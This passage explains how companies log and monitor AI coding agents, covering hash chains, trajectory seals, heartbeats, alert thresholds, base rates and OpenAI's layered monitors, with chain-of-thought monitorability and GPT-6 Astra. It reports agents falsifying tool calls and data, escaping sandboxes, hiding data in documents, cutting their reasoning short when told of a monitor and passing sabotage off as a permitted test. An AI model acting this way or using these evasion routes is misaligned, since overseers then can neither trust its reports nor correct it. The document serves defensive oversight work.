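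A full copy of the log on another machine also preserves the original text of event 9. The copy has to be append-only and under a separate account. It protects only events that have left the harness, so with the batch settings above, an agent that controlled the harness could still alter events from the last few seconds.

None of these measures shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. METR found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries unchanged.

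Hash chains and signatures also help only if they accompany the log, and a company may receive an agent's trajectory without them. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for locating altered segments in such a trajectory. While a coding agent works, a program around it inserts extra read-only actions, called seals. A secret key and the preceding segment determine which of twelve kinds of action each seal is. A verifier with the key works out which seals should appear and looks for mismatches.

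An altered segment has about a one-in-twelve chance of matching its seal, so additional seals cover pairs of segments and the end of the trajectory. In tests with three coding agents and three models, TrajMark detected between 95.5% and 100% of single edits. When Zeng and colleagues changed one action at random, the method traced 95.8% of the changes to a region of the trajectory, but it couldn't identify the individual action. The seals didn't visibly harm the agents' work, since agents solved 26.9% of tasks with them and 26.3% without.

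The seals don't cover complete commands or their output. Somebody could probably change the database address in a delete command without affecting any seal. Anyone with the key can produce valid seals for a false trajectory. An ordinary failure during the run can also set off an alarm. Zeng and colleagues themselves prefer hash chains and signed logs wherever a trusted program writes the log, as should be the case when a company monitors its own agents.

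### What the agent should do when the pipeline fails

If the pipeline stops accepting events, the agent can carry on unobserved, slow down or stop. The default is often to carry on. OpenTelemetry's Go library, for example, drops spans when its buffer is full unless the developer chooses to make the program wait (*batch_span_processor.go*). Dropping spans is a poor default for an agent that may have found a production password, though it makes sense for a web server, where a missing trace matters less than a page that won't load.

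Making the agent wait gives the pipeline time to catch up, but the harness itself has to wait. Dash0, a monitoring company, warns that if only the collector blocks, the applications' buffers fill up instead, and the applications then drop events at a point where the loss often can't be measured.

Stopping is the safest choice for actions that nobody can undo. LogAct requires a durable log entry before each action, so an agent can't act without a working log, which is known as failing closed. But a fault in the log could halt all 1,000 agents at once, some of them halfway through a database migration.

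A company can choose differently for different actions. During an outage, the harness could let the agent continue reading files and running tests while saving events to its own disk, since the small events of one agent take up only 69 MB a day. Nobody would be watching the agent during that time, so the harness should hold back any irreversible action until the connection returns. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible applied here, the harnesses would hold back less than one call a second across all 1,000 agents. Recognising those calls is the hard part, particularly among terminal commands.

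### Telling a broken feed from a quiet agent

During event 3, the agent waits two minutes for the staging database and nothing new appears on the operator's screen. The screen would look the same if the collector had crashed.

A feed can stay broken for months without its operator noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs. These logs record changes to customers' accounts, such as new users and access keys, and have nothing to do with agents. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers in February 2026 and fixed it within two and a half hours of opening an incident.

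OpenAI could rebuild only part of the missing record from other data, and the details of who had made each change were permanently lost. The company has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. Checking each type separately matters because the total number of events can look normal while one type disappears.

Volume alerts work less well for a single agent, which may have good reasons to do nothing for several minutes. A heartbeat is a small message that the harness sends at regular intervals even when the agent is idle. If it includes the number of the latest event, the operator can tell these situations apart:

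| Heartbeat | Latest event number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Same as on the screen | The agent is quiet |
| Arrives | Higher than on the screen | Events are late or missing |
| Doesn't arrive | Unknown | The agent may be working unobserved |

When heartbeats stop, the screen should show the agent's state as unknown instead of continuing to show a green light. Heartbeats also need to take the same route as the events, because otherwise they can keep arriving when events are being lost.

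The heartbeat interval also affects how soon the operator learns of a failure. If the harness sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the alarm waits for three to go missing, the operator may learn of the failure after 30 seconds, which is longer than the time between event 9 and event 11. A two-second interval would cut this to about six seconds, provided that heartbeats skip the batching, but it would also cause more false alarms from brief network faults.

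Queue size can give an earlier warning. OpenTelemetry defines a standard metric for the number of spans waiting in the capture buffer, and a steady rise means the pipeline is falling behind and may soon lose events. Neither this metric nor a heartbeat can reveal an event the harness never wrote, because such an event leaves no gap in the numbering. Finding those events requires a second record, such as the kernel's list of network connections.

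## Turning events into alerts

No team could read every event from 1,000 agents that produce 200 events a second, so monitors have to pick out the sessions an operator should look at. A monitor can be a fixed rule, a metric with a threshold, a statistical comparison with past behaviour, or a model that reads the whole trajectory. Rules are the fastest and cheapest to run, while models can detect the widest range of mistakes, so a company will usually need several monitors.

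### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever an event meets a written condition. For the database example, the rule could be:

alert if the target is a production database and the login is not on this agent's list.

Event 9 meets both conditions. Checking them takes almost no time or computing power, so nearly all the delay comes from the pipeline that carries the event. If the harness checks the rule before it runs a tool call, it can block the connection.

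The rule depends on accurate fields. If the target field contains only the variable name DATABASE_URL, the rule never fires, and nobody gets an error message. A rule also covers only the mistakes its author thought of. This one would not fire if an agent emailed the configuration file, including the password, to a supplier.

Rules can also count events. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats three calls to the same tool with the same input as the sign of a loop. But programs often repeat a request while they wait for something. One of the study's own traces contains 1,591 identical checks of a message queue, although the fault in that run was an oversized response. A company would have to exempt such checks from the rule, and after enough exemptions it becomes hard to tell what the rule still covers.

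### Metrics with thresholds

A metric can be monitored by setting a threshold that triggers an alert. For example, a company could raise an alert when more than 20% of tool calls in the past five minutes have failed. This would catch a broken login service that affects hundreds of agents. Similar thresholds can catch runaway spending.

The averaging causes a delay. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate from 2% to 40% while the number of calls per minute stays constant. After t minutes, the five-minute average, in per cent, is

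r(t) = (40t + 2(5 − t)) / 5,

which passes 20% after about 2 minutes and 22 seconds. A one-minute window would cut this to 28 seconds, but short windows contain fewer calls and produce more false alarms. Windows for a single agent have the same problem. The median Copilot turn has about four tool calls, so one harmless failure would put the rate at 25%.

Thresholds take little computation because the monitor only keeps a few running totals. But a threshold on the error rate would miss event 11, because the delete command succeeds. The company could count deleted records instead, but that number would rise only after the command had deleted them.

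### Comparison with past behaviour

Instead of choosing a threshold by hand, a company can let past sessions define what is normal. A common measure is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the new value, μ is the average of past values and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. The monitor might raise an alert when z is greater than 3.

How well this works depends on how much durations normally vary. Zhang and colleagues delayed some tool calls by about 15 seconds, and the median affected call took 15.0 seconds longer than in a normal run. When they added the same delay to requests between agents, the measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the second agent's work varied in duration. If the standard deviation were half a second for tool calls and ten seconds for requests between agents, a 15-second delay would give a z of 30 for the tool call and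 1.5 for the request, so only the tool call would trigger an alert.

The monitor can also flag rare actions. If the coding agent connected to a production database in only 2 of its last 10,000 sessions, a monitor that flags anything rarer than one session in 1,000 would catch event 9, even if nobody had written a rule about production databases. The calculation is quick and takes little compute, but the company first has to collect thousands of comparable sessions.

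A monitor that compares events with past behaviour can miss bad behaviour that is already common. If engineers' agents have been using the production login for months, the monitor will treat event 9 as normal. A new model or tool can also make harmless sessions look strange for the first few days.

False alarms also multiply when a monitor compares many things at once. If it checks 50 independent features of each session, and each check wrongly fires once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of at least one false alarm per session is

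1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

### Models that read the trajectory

A language model can read the task and the agent's steps so far and estimate the probability that the agent has departed from its instructions. The monitor raises an alert if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. In the database example, the model could compare the word "staging" in event 1 with the address in event 9. It could also detect that the reassuring message in event 12 is wrong.

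Reading the whole trajectory matters because steps that are acceptable on their own can cause harm together. Suppose an agent reads a customer list to answer a question about sales, saves its notes in a project folder and later sends the folder to a supplier. The agent's job permits each of these actions, but if the notes contain customers' names, the agent has given personal data to an outsider. Similarly, a $50 refund may be routine, but 400 of them in an afternoon could be a serious loss.

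A sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each action is acceptable by itself, because the effect of an action depends on what earlier actions left behind, which here was names in a folder.

A rule that tracks earlier events can catch sequences that somebody has foreseen. For example, it could flag any message the agent sends to an outsider after reading customer data. That rule would also flag many harmless messages, so a person or program would have to check each flagged message for names.

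OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions and took a series of steps to try to obtain them. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. An agent that works for days has more opportunities to combine steps in this way, whether or not it plans to from the start.

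The main drawbacks are computation and delay. If the monitor rereads the full trajectory after every step, the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Checking after every tenth step cuts the reading to about a tenth but lets the agent take up to nine more steps before the next check. The monitor also takes time to produce a verdict, and a ten-second verdict would use up 40% of the 25 seconds between event 9 and event 11.

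In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the median full trace had about 108,000 tokens, and the longest had about 638,000. Having the model DeepSeek-v4-pro read all 275 traces once cost $16.45, or about six cents each. Shortening the traces to one line per span reduced the cost to $1.91, or 0.7 cents each, and the model's first diagnosis was correct slightly more often. At these rates, reading 100,000 similar sessions a day would cost about $6,000 daily with full traces and $700 with shortened ones.

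A detailed investigation costs far more. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments.

### A test on 275 traces

The same study by Zhang and colleagues also measures how well models diagnose faults from these records. They used five applications, each with several agents working together on a task such as writing a database query or screening job candidates. They planted ten types of fault, one at a time, in the tools, model calls and messages. For each application, they ran five inputs with each fault and added five normal runs, which gave 275 traces in total. They used one model for all the agents, with settings that keep its output as consistent as possible between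 runs.

Zhang and colleagues removed every label that gave away the fault, then asked five language models to rank the likely fault types, with "no fault" as an option. The table shows how often DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five, included the right answer in its top three when given the short traces. The guardrail in the ninth row is a check that should block forbidden requests.

| Planted fault | Sign in the trace | Correct in top three, out of 25 |
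|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | The tool records an error | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | The request records a timeout | 23 |
| Slow tool | A delay of about 15 seconds | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | The recipient differs from the normal run | 10 |
| Slow reply between agents | The same delay, mixed with normal variation | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | The output differs from the normal run | 4 |
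| Call sent to the wrong tool | The tool differs from the normal run | 3 |
| Loop | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail bypass | The guardrail passes a forbidden request | 1 |
| Oversized response | Output more than 1.3 times the normal size | 0 |

DeepSeek's first guess at the fault type was right for 24.8% of the faulty traces, and the smaller models managed between 13.6% and 19.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 9%. DeepSeek's first guess at the faulty component was right in 31% of cases, and it got both the component and the fault type right in 22%.

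The result for loops is the most useful one for choosing monitors. Zhang and colleagues had checked that every loop trace contained at least three identical calls, and the short traces included a column counting the repeats. A one-line rule that counts identical calls would therefore have found all 25 loops, while one of the best available models listed the right fault in two. Nobody knows how many false alarms the rule would have raised, because Zhang and colleagues left rule-based monitors for later work. Still, it makes little sense to pay for a model to detect loops that a counter can find.

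The models did better on some faults when they could compare a trace with a normal run of the same task. For Qwen3-14B, the largest of the smaller models, this raised the share of correct top-three answers by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. It didn't help with guardrail bypasses, because the guardrail's verdict was "pass" in both runs and the records looked the same. A monitor would need the policy to tell them apart. Live sessions rarely have a matching normal run, but a company could compare them with runs of similar tasks.

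These scores probably understate how useful such a monitor would be, because an operator can act on an alert that doesn't identify the fault. But the models usually labelled guardrail bypasses as "no fault", so those cases would have produced no alert. The planted faults also came from the agents' surroundings, so the study provides little evidence about agents that make bad choices in a working system, like the one in the database example.

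Models can also be inconsistent monitors. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek again on the same traces, its first answer changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, ran out of space before giving a usable answer for a third of the traces. A company has to decide in advance whether a missing verdict counts as an alert.

### Why most alerts are false

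Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when bad sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day, and an operator would want to stop 10 of them. A monitor flags 90% of these bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are true is

P(bad | alert) = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of sessions that are bad (0.0001), t is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags (0.9) and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (0.01). The answer is 0.9%, or fewer than one alert in a hundred.

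A second monitor can check what the first one flagged. In the table, it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, and an operator spends five minutes on each alert that remains.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | True alerts | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | | |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Kept by the second monitor | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 2.4 hours |

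With one monitor, the company would need more than ten people reviewing alerts full-time, assuming they stayed attentive. With two monitors, one person could review all 29 alerts in a morning, but the company would miss about 1.4 bad sessions a day on average instead of one.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last bad session. If the first monitor caught all 10 bad sessions, the share of alerts that are true would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Halving its false alarm rate instead would raise the share to 1.8%.

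The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it reads only 1% of sessions. If it cost 50 times as much per session as the first, it would add about half to the total bill. But the two monitors have to make different mistakes. If both were similar models that flagged the same harmless commands, the second might keep 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, and only 4% of the remaining alerts would be true.

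To match this pair, a single monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 15,000 harmless sessions in a row without a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues had only 25 normal traces, of which DeepSeek correctly classified 22 and Qwen3-14B 24. Wang and colleagues' monitor flagged none of its 24 clean runs, but a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate could have done the same by luck.

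The number of alerts can be useful even when individual alerts are unreliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks how often its monitors flag a model's behaviour at successive stages of training. In the example above, the first monitor flags about 1,009 sessions a day, and that number would typically vary by about 32 by chance. If it jumped to 1,400 after an update, something would almost certainly have changed, even though most of the alerts were still false. The change could be in the agents' behaviour or only in how they phrase things, so somebody would have to read a sample of the flagged sessions to find out.

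### Matching monitors to the risk

A company can't run its most thorough monitor before every step, so it has to decide which steps to check with it. Partnership on AI's 2025 paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases this decision on three factors: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily somebody could undo it), and affordances (what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions).

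Partnership on AI recommends more reliable real-time monitoring as stakes rise, agents can do more and their actions become harder to undo. This monitoring includes checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure. Stakes are high for tasks that involve health or sensitive financial data and low for summarising a text. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.

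The database example shows why a company should apply these factors to each action as well as to the task. Partnership on AI lists work in a test environment as reversible, so the engineer's request in event 1 would seem to need only light monitoring. At event 9, the task becomes high-stakes and irreversible, and a harness that rated it only at the start would miss the change.

The factors can also conflict. Scheduling is on the low-stakes list, but a scheduling agent sends invitations, and sent messages are on the irreversible list. One way to settle such cases is to estimate what a check is worth. If p is the chance that a step goes wrong, L is the loss if it does and s is the share of the loss that the check would prevent, the check pays for itself when

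p × L × s > cost of the check.

If a step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, a check that would prevent 80% of the loss is worth up to $4. Having a model read a short trace costs 0.7 cents, well below that limit, but five minutes of an operator's time at $60 an hour costs $5, which is too much. If the possible loss were only $50, the check would be worth 0.4 cents, and the model would also be too expensive. The chance of failure is usually a guess, so this calculation works better for ranking steps than for setting exact budgets.

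Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who receive its alerts. Its proposal doesn't include a test of whether companies that follow it have fewer failures.

### OpenAI's monitoring from March to October 2026

Several accounts OpenAI has published of how it monitors its own agents show it moving from later review towards earlier intervention. In March, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company reviewed internal coding sessions after they had ended. Its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read the agents' tool calls and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. This can reveal patterns of bad behaviour, but when an agent runs for 25 hours, the first alert may come a day after the agent misbehaves, too late to intervene.

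OpenAI then had trouble with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour getting around the limits of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

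OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. In July it reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gave no numbers. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm because it timed out first, so "low severity" seems generous. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier mistakes in the replays, which makes the improvement harder to measure.

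In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the monitoring as an extra layer of defence but rejected it as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around restrictions. Even a monitor that caught 95% of attempts, independently of each other, would have only a 0.6% chance of catching 100 in a row. Monitoring works best when attempts are rare, which depends on how developers train the model.

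In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system that follows the same logic as the two-monitor example. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

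OpenAI set two 30-minute targets. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes stop harmless work because nobody could clear it in time, but an agent can't keep running just because people are still undecided.

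Together, the targets allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That could be soon enough for an attack that takes days, but the delete command in the database example would need a faster safeguard.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by type of work. A spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it may not apply to customers' agents. Anthropic's two-stage checks on model outputs reached 1%, but the two systems do different jobs.

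OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a later version with four layers. Their tasks, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises them, are:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Check the model's internal activity and accept some false alarms |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
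| 2: investigative agent | Reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine evidence |
| 3: automated investigation | Compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records, for sensitive work |

The system also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes layer 0, which can catch behaviour that the probes can't recognise. The sample has a 5% chance of including such behaviour if it occurs in one session, and a 64% chance of including it at least once if it occurs in 20. Sampling can therefore reveal behaviour that the probes repeatedly miss, but it is unlikely to stop the first incident.

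The most advanced training runs and internal Codex sessions go straight to the reviewer, without probes. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the harness summarises older messages, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is on, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

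Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison by a Spanish-language technology site, reports that outside frontier training, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts to people are turned off for internal Codex sessions. If an office closed at 6 p.m. on Friday and reopened at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours.

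OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. As Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out, the company ran this test itself and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew what the attack looked like when it strengthened the system.

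In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. This is better evidence because it shows that the system can work on a real incident, but it doesn't show how many other incidents the system missed.

OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers who use its most capable models. Flagged cases from these customers don't routinely go to OpenAI's own reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and companies can have alerts sent to their own security teams. An engineer with no training in investigating incidents may then have to judge the alert.

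## What events show about an agent's reasoning, and what they do not

When an alert about event 9 reaches the engineer, the log already shows that the agent connected to the production database. The engineer will also want to know why. Recorded events are good evidence of what happened, weaker evidence of what caused it, and even weaker evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

### What happened, what caused it and what the agent was aiming at

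Events show fairly directly what happened. Event 9 gives the time, the login and the address, which the company can compare with the kernel's record and the database's log. An entry can be false, like the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts, but a second record can often show whether it is.

A cause is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the failed login in event 3 caused the agent to connect to the production database, the agent would not have connected had the login worked. The log contains only the run in which the login failed. An operator can guess at the other outcome from the order of events, or run the agent again with a working login.

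Some causes of an agent's behaviour predate the log. The Decoder reports that METR, when it called for independent investigations of incidents, distinguished an agent's reasoning during an incident from the root cause, which may be a training run that reinforced the behaviour. The twelve events could not show whether training had rewarded the model for getting around failed logins.

Here, an agent's aim means an outcome that it would keep working towards if circumstances changed. An agent that aims only to delete test records would stop looking for logins once it had a working one, while an agent that aims to collect passwords would keep looking. A claim about an agent's aims is therefore a claim about how it would act in many runs that nobody has seen. Such a claim can be true whether or not the model wants anything in the human sense.

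The engineer can stop the agent at event 9 without knowing its aim, because the connection is unwanted either way. The aim matters more afterwards. If the agent picked the wrong entry from a confusing file, the company should fix the file. If the agent was collecting passwords, the company should change them all and take the same model out of its other agents.

### Several aims behind event 7

At event 7, the agent reads the configuration file. An agent looking for the staging login would do this, and so would an agent collecting passwords. Bayes' theorem shows how much the event should change an operator's mind:

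odds after = odds before × P(event | harmful aim) / P(event | innocent aim).

If both kinds of agent are equally likely to read the file, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how alarming the file's contents look.

Suppose that one session in 1,000 has a harmful aim, so the odds are 1 to 999. The operator then sees an event that is 20 times more likely when the aim is harmful than when it is not, such as the agent copying the production password into a new file. The odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. An operator who accused the agent of stealing passwords on this evidence would be wrong about 98% of the time.

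A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 29%, but events within one session are rarely independent. If the agent copies the password into a file and later opens that file, the second event adds little evidence beyond the first.

The most useful events are those that only one of the two aims requires. An agent collecting passwords would keep searching after it connected, try logins that the task doesn't need, or send the password somewhere else. Event 12, where the agent reports that the old test records are gone, doesn't help much because it fits both an honest mistake and a cover-up.

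If the recorded events don't separate the aims, the company can run the model again. It restores the files and the conversation from shortly before the suspicious step, puts them in a sandbox with fake databases, and changes one thing at a time. (Replaying the log wouldn't help, because it doesn't run the model.)

| Change | An agent that picked the wrong login | An agent collecting passwords |
|---|---|---|
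| The staging login works | Never looks for another one | Still searches for passwords |
| The file labels both logins clearly | Uses the staging login | Still copies or tries the production login |
| The instructions forbid production access | Stays out | May connect anyway or hide the attempt |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The missing instruction therefore explains most of the attacks, but not the two that occurred under the more explicit instructions.

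Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a company that ran such a task 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The model may also recognise the rerun as a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. AISI doesn't know how much this affects Astra's behaviour. Reruns exaggerate the danger if the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, and understate it if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

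### The chain of thought as an event

A harness can record a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, as an event. Before event 9, the agent might have written, "Staging login fails. The file has another one. Try that." An agent that made a mistake is more likely to write this than one collecting passwords, so the text is some evidence of a mistake. But the model produced this text in the same way as its other output, and only experiments can show whether it gives the real cause of the action.

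To test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer, researchers usually add a hint to a question, check that the hint changes the model's answers, and see whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) was an influential early study of this kind and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, but researchers still use the method.

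A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately explains how the model reached its answer. It is monitorable if a reader can learn from it what a monitor needs to know. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain can support monitoring without being faithful. For example, if an agent wrote that it preferred the production login because it looked newer, the word "production" would justify an alert even if the agent had invented the reason.

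OpenAI measures monitorability with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some, a monitor must detect whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it must identify the steps behind a correct solution, such as the theorems used in a proof. In the rest, it must predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task that is impossible to solve honestly.

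The tests with hints involve a statistical difficulty, because each run takes place either with the hint or without it. Suppose a model passes 40% of runs without a hint and 70% with one. The hint must have produced at least 30 of every 70 successes, or

R = (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

It could have produced as many as 60 of the 70 if it also spoiled answers that would otherwise have been right. *Learning to Be Monitored* accordingly derives upper and lower bounds on how many of the affected runs a monitor catches. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the minimum share R and computes

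score = min(share of hinted successes that the monitor attributes to the hint / R, 1).

If the monitor attributes 30% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.30/0.43, or 0.70. However, a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect score, so the score needs to be reported with a false alarm rate.

OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that blamed the hint every time would score 1 × 0 = 0. But a high score is little evidence that a given alert is correct. The first monitor in the example with 100,000 sessions a day would score 0.89, even though over 99% of its alerts were false.

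Hints can also mislead the people running the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored worse than an older one, partly because its chain of thought discussed a hint that made no measurable difference to its answer. The monitor correctly detected the hint, but the test counted this as a false alarm. An operator reading a live log faces the same problem, because a fact can appear in an agent's reasoning without changing what the agent does.

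### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The Astra system card reports a substantial fall in monitorability. OpenAI compared monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most output lengths.

The monitor that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in places such as the first letters of lines, while Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

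Most of the fall comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. The difference mostly disappears when Astra writes at length, except in two groups of tests where the planted information shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought contained a justification that looked independent of it. Wording also matters. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting around a restriction.

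OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that would help a model avoid a monitor:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their style or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that obeyed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
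| Deliberately wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor caught after OpenAI told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long, and took this as a sign that better reasoning hadn't made models better at disguising it. Longer chains are harder to control, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the table. But at the same chain length, GPT-5.5 controlled only 1.7% and Astra controlled 60.9%.

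A model can control the text of its chain of thought without hiding anything in it. Many of the instructions concern style, such as alternating capital and small letters, and a monitor can still read the result. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. In another, more worrying example from OpenAI, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its chain of thought contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

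OpenAI also tested evasion directly by telling Astra to attack a decoy server. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a chain-of-thought monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that a monitor was reading the model's reasoning, without asking the model to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no chain of thought. A monitor that also read the actions still caught all of them.

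OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models like Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. This qualification is fair, but in the decoy test Astra wrote less after a mere mention of the monitor.

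The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. OpenAI's system card warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave the company much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI is still investigating why control increased, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation per word. Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about its successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't.

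### When a task needs long reasoning

The main argument for reading chains of thought is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word. To solve problems that need more, it has to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. On this view, a complicated harmful plan should leave visible traces even if the model would otherwise conceal it.

OpenAI tested whether models could hide their reasoning by giving them a programming job together with a secret maths problem, whose answer they had to hide in the code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither Astra nor Sol could solve them undetected. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could solve when working openly. Astra solved these, but a monitor reading its reasoning and actions noticed every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal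 necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

This test is good evidence that a monitor can spot reasoning that looks out of place. The monitor had instructions to look for advanced maths, which stands out in a programming session. Harmful reasoning that resembles the job is harder to recognise. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra step-by-step instructions for sabotage, and in one run Astra sent requests to an unmonitored server while describing the change as a small, permitted test. A specialised monitor read everything, but it accepted this explanation and didn't flag the change. Such failures were rare.

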